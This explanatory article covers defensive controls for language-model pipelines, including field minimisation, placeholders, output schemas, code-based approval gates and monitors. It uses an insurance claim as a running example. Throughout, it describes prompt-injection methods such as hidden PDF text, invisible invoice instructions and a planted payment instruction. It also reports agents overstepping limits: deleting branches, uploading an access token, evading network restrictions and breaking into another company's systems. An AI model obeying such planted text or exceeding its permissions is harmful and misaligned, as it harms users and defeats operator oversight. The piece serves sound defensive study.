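# Architectural controls for language-model pipelines: input fields, output schemas, evidence pointers, approval gates and audit logs

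## What the controls are and where they sit in a pipeline

Architectural controls are restrictions that ordinary program code places around a language model, without changing the model itself. They determine which data the model receives, what form its answer may take, and what the software may do with that answer. Organisations need these controls where an answer leads to an action, such as issuing a refund, sending an email or deleting a file.

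A language model continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, and the surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The process starts from a text called the prompt, which usually combines a developer's instructions with a question and some documents. A tool call is output in an agreed format, such as the name of a payment function followed by an amount and an account. The model only writes the call, and other software has to read it and carry it out.

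A pipeline is a program that passes data through fixed steps, one or more of which call a language model. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step, and tools run in a loop until the task ends. Much of the research on architectural controls concerns agents, but its results carry over to pipelines, where the controls are usually easier to apply because the developer knows the steps before any data arrives.

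Generating text this way does not guarantee that it is correct. Training makes bad continuations rarer but still possible, and no step of the loop checks the text against the facts. The model produces a sentence giving an invoice total of 460 euros by the same calculation whether the actual total is 460 or 640. Always picking the most likely token makes the output repeatable, but it can still be wrong. Testing reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report for one of its recent models, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

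### A claim for 640 euros

A traveller claims 640 euros from an insurer for a hotel stay they had to cancel because of illness. The file contains a free-text letter, the hotel's invoice, a doctor's note and the policy wording, along with the traveller's name, birth date and bank account. The policy pays at most 5,000 euros. The insurer's pipeline passes the file to a language model, which assesses the claim, and the pipeline may then pay. The payment is a consequential action, meaning a step that changes something outside the pipeline.

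In a second version of the case, the letter also contains a planted instruction to pay the policy limit. The rest of the file is the same.

### Why a model might propose the wrong payment

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by the AI company Anthropic about the safeguards of its coding agent, separates four causes of a dangerous action. The first is an honest mistake about the facts or about how far an action reaches. In the insurance case, the model might read 640 as 6,400. The second is doing more than the user authorised in pursuit of the user's goal, as when a model asked to assess a claim also issues the payment. The third is prompt injection, which occurs in the second version of the letter. The fourth is a model with aims of its own. Anthropic reported not seeing this in practice, though it evaluates each release for it.

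Agents exceed their instructions often enough that developers can measure it. Anthropic's internal log records one agent that deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, compared with 0 percent for its successor, Astra. In a different set of tests, however, independent evaluators saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on open-source maintainers.

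An observer often cannot tell from the proposed payment alone which cause produced it, but a check on the payment works without that knowledge. A rule that no payment may exceed the amount claimed stops both the 6,400 euros from the misreading and the 5,000 euros from the planted instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies this approach more generally by treating the model as an untrusted component and setting the same security requirements for manipulation, model error and misaligned objectives.

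### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the model's input, written by someone without authority, that the model treats as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents as a single sequence of tokens, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes. A developer can label the documents, but the labels are tokens too. In a direct injection the user is the attacker, while in an indirect injection the user is harmless and the instruction is in outside material that the model has to process. The letter is an indirect case because the insurer operates the pipeline and the letter is material for it. Indirect injections are also harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports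 low failure rates for direct attacks on that model and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and external content.

The planted text need not be visible to a person. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that existed only in the PDF's text layer. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, solved all six. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an October 2026 campaign in which fraudulent invoices for about 88,000 dollars carried invisible instructions for any AI agent reading the recipient's mail. Planted text can also fit in a short data field. In a test described in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) sent a customer of the bank 0.02 euros and put an instruction in the transfer's description. When the customer asked for recent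 transactions, the bank's assistant could deliver a phishing message.

A successful injection may leave the original task intact. *SecPO* (2026) presents a training method that cut attack success by about a factor of ten, and examines the attacks that still worked. In 75 of 140 such cases on one benchmark, the model completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The insurer could therefore receive a sound assessment of the hotel claim and a proposal to pay 5,000 euros, and would not be able to detect the attack from the quality of the assessment.

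### The model proposes, other code decides

The architecture's central rule is that the model proposes a structured action and separate code decides whether to run it. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, calls the model the proposer "rather than the last writer to the world". In an example from the technology publisher O'Reilly, an agent approves invoices under a written policy that caps payments at 50,000 dollars, allows only vendors from an approved registry, and requires a person's consent above 10,000 dollars. When the agent proposes to pay 1,200,000 dollars, the code compares that amount with the cap, discards the proposal and notifies someone, regardless of what caused the agent to propose it.

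For this to work, the action has to arrive as typed fields, because a program can compare an amount with a limit but cannot reliably interpret "please settle this one generously". The check also has to be conventional code, because a second language model judging whether the payment looked dangerous would be open to the same kind of manipulation.

The choice of rule matters as much as having one. If the insurer's code compares the proposed amount only with the policy limit, the planted instruction succeeds, because the proposed 5,000 euros equals the limit and does not exceed it. The code has to compare the payment with the 640 euros claimed and take that figure from the claim record, because the attacker could have influenced a figure that the model copied from the letter. Even then, a payment of 640 euros would pass if the doctor's note covered the wrong week. Koomullil distinguishes checking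 that an output meets a stated specification, which code can do, from checking that it is correct about the world, which would require a formal description of the world.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter principle: once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper offers six design patterns that meet this principle to differing degrees. The principle is hard for the insurer to apply because the letter is untrusted and the claim cannot proceed without it. A workable reading is that the letter may supply facts for the assessment, but the decision to pay, the amount and the payee depend on records and approvals that the letter's author cannot write.

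### Defences inside the model

Developers can also make the model itself more resistant by training it to rank instructions above documents, adding warnings to the prompt, or marking untrusted passages with special delimiters, a technique called spotlighting. These measures lower the failure rate. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports prompt defences that reduced one model's failures from 100 percent to 1 percent and three other models' failures to 0. But it also reports an attack that always defeated GPT-4.1-mini's strongest single prompt defence within 50 queries, while 900 queries against Claude Sonnet 5 all failed. A developer would therefore have to repeat the validation for each model.

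An attacker who can retry can also succeed more often than the single-attempt rate suggests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time at one attempt, 33.6 percent at ten and 63.0 percent at a hundred. The problem persists in newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks under a limit of 150 queries and 66 percent under the largest budget.

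In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested both kinds of defence on the same tasks. They used two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 156 attack episodes for each defence and model. Their external monitor is code that permits only the calls the user's request justifies.

| Defence and measure | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
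|---|---|---|
| No defence: model obeyed the attacker | 67% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt: model obeyed | 65% | 55% |
| Spotlighting and a detector: model obeyed | 12% | 0% |
| External monitor: model proposed the attacker's call | 64% | 84% |
| External monitor: the call got through | 1.3% | 7.7% |

On the larger model, spotlighting with a detector did better than the monitor, but the attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the defence. The monitor let little through even though the models proposed the attacker's call in most episodes. Its advantage is that a developer can read and tighten its rules, but careless rules give little protection. Of 33 working attack variants, a plain list of permitted tools would have admitted 27, simple checks on the arguments 18, careful checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. In the researchers' simulations, the harm that still got past the strongest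 monitor came from permitted actions with false content, such as a report that the agent was allowed to write but whose text was untrue.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates both kinds of assurance in one system. The code that authorises actions uses only the channel through which an input arrived, not its wording, so Shkolnikov could prove, by checking every case, that untrusted text cannot authorise an action. Shkolnikov could only measure the written answer's resistance to planted text, which was 94 percent on a held-out test and 87 percent against attackers who adapted.

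Such a proof covers only the paths and rules that the designer included. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards off, got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages and broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. No outside attacker directed them. The service could make requests that the agents could not make themselves, and nothing checked those requests. An outdated rule can fail just as badly. O'Reilly describes an attack on the business-software company Salesforce in which customer data could be sent to an address that was still on the approved list after it had expired and researchers had bought it for about five dollars. Training and prompting are therefore still useful as a further layer, because rules may have gaps and a model that rarely proposes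 bad actions is less likely to get one through.

### What people build in practice

Many existing pipelines have few controls between the model and the outside world. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public workflows from n8n, an open-source platform on which users connect apps and services as a diagram of steps. The study traced paths of up to six steps from each model step to any step that could affect an external service, such as by sending an email or writing to a database.

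Model output could reach an external service without human mediation in 68.32 percent of the sampled workflows. It could do so directly in 1,592 workflows (26.52 percent) and through workflow logic in another 2,509 (41.80 percent). Another 167 workflows (2.78 percent) had a human approval step on the path. In the rest, the researchers could not trace a path from a model to an external action.

The figure for workflow logic probably overstates how much control the designs have, because it includes any branching or parsing step. A step that only tidies the format of an answer counts the same as one that compares a payment with a limit. The figure for human approval is also an overstatement, because a workflow counted as human-gated if one path required approval, even if another bypassed the reviewer. However, public templates are often demonstrations, and company pipelines that move real money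 may be stricter. The study also did not observe any of the designs running.

One workflow in the sample resembles the insurance case. A model extracts the amounts from an invoice. Code then repairs the format, removes duplicates and looks for a matching database record, and ambiguous cases go to a person. Tang and colleagues point out that these steps do not fully validate the extracted values against the original invoice. If the model turned 640 into 460, the incorrect record could still pass if it was well-formed and unique.

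### The controls in the order the claim meets them

A pipeline with the full set of controls would handle the hotel claim as follows.

1. Code selects the fields that the assessment needs and leaves out the rest. The birth date, for instance, stays behind unless a policy condition depends on age.
2. Code withholds sensitive attributes, which are fields whose exposure or use could harm a person, or replaces them with placeholders. The model sees a meaningless token where the bank account stood, and code outside the model restores the number when it is time to pay.
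3. A quarantined call reads the letter. This is a model call without tools that can return only restricted output, such as a cancellation date and a reason from a fixed list.
4. An output schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields, types and values, fixes the form of the assessment. Constrained decoding can enforce it during generation by blocking every next token that would break the schema.
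5. Code compares the values with the insurer's own records, because an amount of 5,000 euros can be perfectly well formed.
6. The assessment must contain evidence pointers, fields that identify the exact passage or record on which each statement rests. Code checks that the passages exist, and a further check addresses whether they support the statement.
7. The payment waits at an approval gate, which it cannot pass without a recorded, valid decision. A person may make that decision, though reviewers grow less attentive as requests accumulate. The key that authorises the transfer sits in a component that the model and its agent process cannot reach, an arrangement called credential confinement.
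8. An audit log, protected against later changes, records the inputs, outputs, checks, decisions and actions from the first step onward, so that the insurer can reconstruct why the traveller received 640 euros, or 5,000.

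## Limiting the input to the fields the task needs

Field selection is the first control applied to the claim, before the model runs. A field that never enters the prompt cannot leak through the model's answer or through the company that hosts the model, and text planted in that field cannot steer the assessment. However, if the selection removes a fact the task needs, the model may guess it.

### From the decision to a list of fields

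The developer starts with the question the model call has to answer. For the hotel claim, the question is whether the policy covers the cancellation, and for how much. The developer then lists the facts that could change the answer: the dates of the stay, the reason for cancelling, the period in which the traveller was unfit to travel, the price, any refund from the hotel, the amount claimed and the terms of the policy. The list excludes the bank account number because it would not affect the assessment. For each fact on the list, the developer finds the narrowest field that holds it.

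A listed fact can go into the prompt exactly, in a more general form, or not at all. If the policy has no age condition, the birth date can be left out. If the policy excludes travellers over 70, an age band is enough if one band ends at 70. A band from 65 to 74 wouldn't show whether the traveller is over 70. Often code can do better by calculating the traveller's age on the day of departure and passing on only whether the condition is met.

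The developer should ask whether the task needs a field before asking how sensitive it is. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Minim* on agents that operate web pages. A small model on the user's own device scores each page element from 0 to 10 for necessity and for sensitivity. Code then removes elements with a necessity below 1, masks the value of necessary elements with a sensitivity of 5 or more, and keeps the rest. In 662 test cases, this preserved 95 percent of the elements critical to the task and exposed a tenth as much irrelevant sensitive content as the full page. A rule that kept the least sensitive fifth of the elements preserved only 4 percent of the critical ones and exposed 38 percent as much irrelevant sensitive content as the full page. Such a rule would remove the doctor's note from the claim file because it is the most sensitive document, and the claim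 would fail without it.

### Data minimisation in the GDPR

This selection is also a legal duty in the European Union. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. California's privacy law has a similar principle. Fines for violations have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning.

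Necessity depends on the purpose, so the insurer may hold bank account details to pay a claim and still have no good reason to include them in the assessment prompt. The data must also be "adequate", so an input too thin for a sound decision fails the standard too. Under Article 5(2), the insurer must be able to demonstrate compliance, and a written list of fields with a reason for each helps it do so. The Regulation sets no numerical limit on how much accuracy the insurer may lose by removing a field.

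### Searching for the smallest sufficient prompt

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turned the principle into an optimisation problem. Take a message x with n sensitive details, such as names, places and dates. Each detail receives one of three actions: retain it, abstract it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or redact it, which leaves only a label for the type of detail. The list of chosen actions is a, and τ(x; a) is the message after code has applied them. The minimal disclosure solves this problem:

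maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)); a)) ≥ γ

Priv measures privacy, F is the model that answers the message, R puts the original details back into its answer, Util scores the result, and γ is the lowest acceptable score. The search maximises privacy while keeping the score at or above γ. The researchers required an answer as good as the one to the full message, and a study with 90 participants supported that choice. Under this requirement, participants preferred the original answer in 32.6 percent of comparisons and the minimised one in 30.5 percent. When the researchers lowered the threshold by one point out of ten, the gap widened to 42.5 percent against 26.6 percent.

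Six details with three possible actions each already give 729 versions of a message, so the search tries them in order:

1. Code redacts one detail, leaves all others intact and checks the answer. It repeats the check with the detail abstracted. A detail that fails both checks stays exact from then on.
2. Code combines the strongest action that each remaining detail passed on its own, and checks the answer to that version.
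3. If the answer is not good enough, code creates new versions, each of which relaxes one detail by one step.
4. A comparison model ranks the waiting versions by privacy, and code checks the most private one next.
5. The search ends with the first version that passes. If none does, the message stays as it was.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user flying from Houston on 25 January and returning on 28 January wanted an itinerary for San Francisco and Yosemite National Park in California. When code redacted San Francisco, the model's output was a request for more information. The search therefore began with a version that abstracted both destinations and redacted everything else, but it failed. The version that eventually passed named Yosemite, abstracted San Francisco and Houston, and left out California and both dates.

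The result is minimal only according to the models used to assess it. GPT-4o classified open-ended answers as good enough or not. The comparison model's privacy rankings matched human rankings in 71 percent of 150 test pairs, and in 89 percent of the pairs on which people largely agreed.

### How much the search could remove

The researchers ran the search with nine models on 315 real chatbot conversations from ShareGPT and WildChat, and on 218 multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medical) and CaseHOLD (legal). The table gives the share of sensitive details for five of the models.

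| Model | Conversations: redacted | Conversations: abstracted | Conversations: retained | Exam questions: redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

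The exam figures seem too high to apply to an insurer. In the medical questions, GPT-4.1 still chose the right answers after the search had redacted 720 of 743 health details. The answer options may have provided enough information, or the questions may have been in the model's training data, a risk the researchers acknowledge. They also used only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times in a row. The result therefore does not show that 97 percent of a doctor's note is unnecessary. The conversations are the better guide, although the researchers chose them because they contained many personal details.

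Asking the model which details it needs, instead of running the search, is a weak basis for the field list. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 marked only 14 percent of the details in the ShareGPT conversations for redaction. On the legal questions, GPT-4.1 could do without 401 of 402 details, yet it marked none for redaction and 380 for abstraction. GPT-5 came closer there, with 87 percent marked for redaction against a possible 99 percent. Favoring abstraction exposes more information, because other models that tried to reconstruct the hidden details recovered 6 to 15 percent of the abstracted ones and 3 to 8 percent of the redacted ones.

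### Newer models still take and send too much

That study's removal rates are for 2025 models, and its GPT and Claude models have since had successors, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. Studies from 2026 measure a related weakness in agents that fetch their own data.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 tasks, each of which the agent could complete using only a defined minimum of data. An item belonged to the minimum only if the agent could not produce a correct result without it. In some tasks, the agent could use the same tool to request either two laboratory values or the patient's whole record. Across all tasks, GPT-5.1 acquired unnecessary personal data in 21 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48 percent. Models that completed more tasks also tended to take more data.

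The source of a fact matters as well as the fact itself. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could get the same value by asking the user, reading a public page or opening a confidential account. Five open-weight models opened the confidential account in 30 percent of runs, and in 45 percent when the user was unavailable. Telling the agents to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the 30 percent rate by about one percentage point. Labelling each source by how intrusive it was lowered the rate by 7 points, and doing both lowered it by 15.

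Agents also share too much data when they call outside services. In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) tested four current models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, on 120 travel, shopping and healthcare tasks. On the everyday tasks, the rate of unauthorised release averaged 84 percent. A privacy instruction in the prompt cut it to 7 percent or less, but task success fell from at least 93 percent to between 55 and 87 percent. They also tested a check outside the model that looks at where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient should have it, then sends the value, asks the user or withholds it. This check cut the rate to 9 percent. Task success stayed at 97 percent, on the generous assumption that users approve every request.

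A pipeline can avoid much of this because the developer writes the database query. If the query names five columns, the model cannot fetch a sixth. The developer still has to consider which fields each recipient needs. For example, a step that asks the hotel to confirm the invoice needs the booking number but not the doctor's dates.

### Dropping text once it has served its purpose

A field that one step needs can be harmful at the next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues address this with the context-minimization pattern, in which the model turns the user's text into a query and code then removes that text before the model processes the result. A model keeps nothing between calls except what the next prompt contains, so code only has to leave the text out of that prompt. In their example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to grant a large discount. The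 model converts the request into a database search for current offers, and the instruction is no longer in its input when it later writes the reply.

The protection depends on what information the conversion keeps. In a medical chatbot from the same paper, a model summarises a patient's symptoms, a doctor or a database supplies the diagnosis, and the model puts it into plain language. If the summary is free text, it can carry an instruction from the patient's message into the last step. A stricter version also drops the summary, but then the reply cannot respond to anything the patient wrote. The paper's other option is to restrict the summary to structured fields without free text, so that it cannot carry an instruction.

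In the insurer's pipeline, the quarantined call converts the letter in this way. The call that assesses the claim receives only the cancellation date and the reason, so the planted instruction does not reach it. The letter can still distort these values, for instance by making the quarantined call return a false date. The assessment also loses anything the two fields cannot express, such as the traveller's remark that the hotel had offered a voucher.

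### Testing the list by removing one field at a time

An ablation test checks the insurer's guesses about which fields matter. The insurer collects past claims with known correct decisions and runs each several times with the full input to measure how much the results normally vary. It then removes one field at a time, repeats the runs and counts the decisions that have become wrong. If errors do not rise beyond the normal variation, the field is a candidate for removal. Otherwise, the insurer tries a more general form of the field before restoring the exact value. With 600 claims, eight fields and three runs each, the test takes 14,400 model calls, plus 1,800 for the baseline.

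The main weakness of testing on a sample of claims is that it can miss rare cases. If a field decides one claim in 200, a random sample of 100 claims has a 61 percent chance of containing no such case. With 600 claims, the chance falls to 5 percent. A field that a policy clause refers to therefore stays in the input in some form, even if it decided none of the sampled claims.

Testing fields one at a time can also mislead when two of them carry the same fact. The dates of the stay may appear in both the invoice and the booking record, so removing either one changes nothing but removing both ruins the assessment. The first combined version of the travel prompt failed in a similar way, although each of its actions had passed on its own. The insurer should therefore finish by removing all the candidates together, and it should repeat the test when it changes models. On the ShareGPT conversations,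 the details the search redacted for GPT-4.1 and the Claude models overlapped with those for GPT-5 by 75 to 85 percent, but for the smallest model the overlap was 15 percent.

### The claim file, field by field

The verdicts below apply to the call that assesses the claim.

| Field | Verdict | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | Keep | 640 euros |
| Policy wording | Keep | The full text, which contains no personal data and may have exclusions in any clause |
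| Hotel invoice | Keep in part | Dates of the stay, price and refund terms, without the guest's address |
| Letter | Generalise | Cancellation date and a reason from a fixed list |
| Doctor's note | Generalise | Dates of unfitness to travel; the diagnosis only if the policy excludes certain conditions |
| Birth date | Remove | Nothing, or whether the traveller meets the policy's age condition |
| Name | Remove | Whether the names on the claim, invoice and note match, as compared by code |
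| Bank account | Remove | Nothing; code supplies the number at payment, with a placeholder if the output has to refer to it |

The letter and the doctor's note are the difficult rows, because something has to read them in full before code can pass on an extract. If an outside provider's model reads them, that provider still receives the diagnosis. The insurer can avoid this by extracting the fields with a small model on its own machines, much as Yu and colleagues do on the user's device.

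Scanned documents need the same treatment as images. *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (2026) describes a local program that masks parts of an image according to the question, so that a question about a car's colour need not reveal its number plate. On a scanned note, the program could mask the diagnosis and leave the dates legible, though the method does not guarantee that nobody can infer the masked content.

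## Keeping sensitive attributes from the model

The model can assess the hotel claim without the traveller's bank account number, but its output may have to refer to the account, or the number may appear in a document it reads. In either case, code can replace the number with a placeholder.

### Replacing the bank account with a placeholder

The substitution takes five steps.

1. Code finds the value. In the claim record the account number has its own column, so code selects it by name. In the letter, a detector has to find it.
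2. Code stores the number in a vault, a separate table that links each placeholder to its real value. Neither the model nor the company that hosts it can read the vault.
3. Code sends the model a placeholder such as ACCT-7F3A. The model's proposal is then to pay 640 euros to ACCT-7F3A.
4. Code checks the placeholder in the proposal. It must match a vault entry exactly, and the entry must be a bank account that belongs to this claim.
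5. The payment component looks up the number and makes the transfer. The bank's confirmation may contain the number again, so code substitutes it once more before any model reads the confirmation.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes the same arrangement for an agent that copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce. The software between the agent and its tools replaces email addresses and phone numbers with tokens, and restores the real values by lookup when the agent passes the tokens to the next tool. In a design from Ready Tensor's *Securing AI Agent Pipelines*, the real value is in the program's memory for about 50 milliseconds, while the tool runs. Code then scans the tool's result for personal data.

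Some systems use realistic substitutes instead of bare placeholders. *SurrogateShield* (2026) gives the example of Sarah Chen becoming Ashley Wise, with a different address and social security number. An encrypted table then restores the originals in the model's answer. Realistic text can be more useful as training data. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that name-recognition models trained on text full of placeholders do poorly on ordinary text. For a payment, a bare placeholder is safer because, if restoration fails, a bank's format check would reject ACCT-7F3A, while a realistic account number could pass as a real one.

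### Where substitution fails

A detector can miss a value. OpenAI's Privacy Filter (2026), which can run on a laptop, marks eight types of text, including account numbers, names and private dates. According to daily.dev's *Introducing OpenAI Privacy Filter*, it has an F1 score of 97.43 percent on a synthetic benchmark. F1 combines the share of identifiers that a detector finds with the share of its findings that are correct. OpenAI's documentation lists uncommon names, initials and domain-specific identifiers among the likely misses, and warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity. None of the eight types is a medical condition, so the diagnosis in the doctor's note would remain. In the *SurrogateShield* example, the tenant's details change, but the landlord's name, Mr. Thompson, also goes undetected and reaches the model unaltered.

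Values also leak when they appear more than once and only some occurrences are replaced. The instructions in *P2Skill* (2026), a method for rewriting requests before they leave the user's device, require replacing every occurrence of a detail, including a first name alone or initials. The traveller might repeat the account number in the letter with spaces between the digits. Code already has the number from the claim record, so it can search every document for it, ignoring spaces, which is more reliable than using a detector. Every occurrence should get the same placeholder, or the model may treat one account as two.

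The model can also alter a placeholder. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) restores a value only if the returned identifier matches an entry in a table on the user's side and passes further local checks, so a rewritten or invented placeholder stays unresolved. The insurer should do the same and send the case to a person, because restoring the closest match could lead it to pay another customer.

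A valid placeholder can stand for the wrong value. Suppose the planted instruction in the letter contains the attacker's account number. The detector finds the number, code replaces it with a placeholder, and the vault stores it under this claim. A check that only confirms the placeholder exists would let the payment through. The vault therefore has to record where each value came from, and the payment component should accept only the account from the claim record.

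Finally, the words around a hidden value may give it away. If code masks the diagnosis but leaves a letterhead from a cancer clinic, the reader can guess the rest. Gu and colleagues look for such clues by masking one passage at a time. A local classifier G estimates how strongly the prompt q exposes each sensitive attribute a, and passage i receives the largest drop that masking it causes:

C(i) = max over a of [G(a | q) − G(a | q without i)], or 0 if no score drops

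If the score for "health condition" is 0.9 with the letterhead and 0.3 without it, the letterhead scores 0.6. The passage's privacy score P(i) is the higher of C(i) and a score from fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address. The method then looks for the set S of passages to hide that maximises

Σ P(i) − λ Σ I(i, j)

The first sum covers the hidden passages. The second covers every linked pair of passages with at least one hidden, where I(i, j) measures how much the two passages help reconstruct each other. A larger λ preserves more context and hides less.

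### Recognising a person from the text that remains

A document can identify its author even when a detector misses nothing. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had disclosed their identities on Reddit, and removed the direct identifiers. They then told models to name each person, using 15 configurations, most with web search. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 percent of interviews. Three open-weight models did so in 15 to 28 percent without search.

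The researchers also tested six protections on 143 of the interviews, with 12 configurations.

| Protection | Mean share of people identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal | 75.1% |
| Masking named entities, such as people and organisations | 62.0% |
| Redacting passages that a model learned to select from earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Masking named entities and paraphrasing | 45.9% |
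| Paraphrasing the selected passages | 48.4% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the attacking model to respect privacy | 21.6% |

The starting rate is high partly because the sample includes only people whom at least one configuration had already identified. Everyone sampled also had a public presence, so an ordinary claimant would probably be harder to find. The protections can still be usefully compared. After entity masking, at least one configuration identified 85.3 percent of the people, because ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a period of time were enough to identify them. False facts protected people better but would ruin a claim file. The privacy instruction protects only against an attacker who uses it. In 37 percent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found the name in its search.

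*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in real data. Its agent identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision. The insurer should therefore treat a masked letter as personal data, because details left in it, such as a traveller's mention of missing their own keynote at a particular conference, can identify the writer.

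### Access to the structure alone

Some tasks allow a stricter arrangement in which the model sees how the data are organised but not their content. *A Cloud-Native Architecture for Human-in-Control LLM-Assisted OpenSearch in Investigative Settings* (Puhani, Brehmer and Prieß, 2026) describes a prototype from the State Police of Schleswig-Holstein in Germany. Investigators there search witness statements and messages, but few know the search engine's query language.

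An investigator types a question in ordinary words. Code adds the index schema, which lists the searchable fields and their types, and a language model turns the question into a query. A second model call checks the query for known errors, such as looking for a person's name in a field meant for searches by meaning. The search engine runs the corrected query and returns both the documents and the query directly to the investigator. The language model never receives the documents, so it cannot leak them or invent passages, and text planted in the evidence cannot reach it.

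The model still reads the question, which may name a suspect, so the police run the model on their own servers. A separate model in the search engine also processes the documents so that they can be searched by meaning, but it generates no text. A wrong query can miss evidence without anyone noticing. The researchers have confirmed that the prototype produces valid queries but have not yet measured how much relevant material it finds.

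Anthropic's arrangement comes close to this when an agent writes a program that moves data between tools. The data stay in the program's environment by default, but the agent sees whatever the program prints or returns, a route that doesn't exist in the police system.

The insurer could use schema-only access to count a customer's earlier claims for cancelled hotels. The letter would still have to go through the quarantined call.

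### Removing a protected characteristic leaves its proxies

An insurer may also withhold an attribute for fairness, so that it cannot influence the decision. Withholding it is not enough, because the decision can have much the same effect if it is based on a proxy, a field that correlates with the missing attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose data include postcodes but not skin colour. If a postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans to people who live there harms one group more than others. Deleting every such field is rarely possible, because many also contain information that the decision legitimately needs.

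Names are an obvious proxy for race. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) compared models' guesses with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported. The best result was 84.7 percent correct, against 68.2 percent for a standard statistical method that uses surnames and addresses.

Models can still infer ethnicity and gender from a résumé after the name is removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 variants of each, which differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. The models inferred gender from several weaker clues combined,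 and one model's score rose from 0.474 with languages only to 0.774 with activities added, and to 0.980 with all four categories.

An employer might respond by deleting the language field. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name* with 620 Australian résumés that listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models still recovered the intended background in 75.7 percent of cases. They always succeeded when the text contained explicit clues, but individual models' success rates ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent with the faintest clues.

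### Whether the clues change decisions

A model may be able to infer a sensitive attribute without acting on it. To test whether it does act on it, researchers give the model two versions of the same application that differ only in the clue to that attribute, and compare the results.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used real mortgage applications to test models that were not told the applicant's race. The two versions in each of its 8,373 pairs had identical finances and differed only in the neighbourhood's relative income, matched to within 10 percent, and its share of minority residents. Three of four small open models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut one model's average gap from 12.0 to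 5.6 points but raised another's from 4.1 to 4.6.

The size of these gaps warrants caution because the prompts lacked credit scores and used a chat format that was not native to the models. They also stated a minority percentage, which is a much plainer clue than a postcode and which a pipeline could leave out. The mixed effect of the instructions is more relevant to an insurer, because it suggests that telling a model to disregard a field is a poor substitute for removing it.

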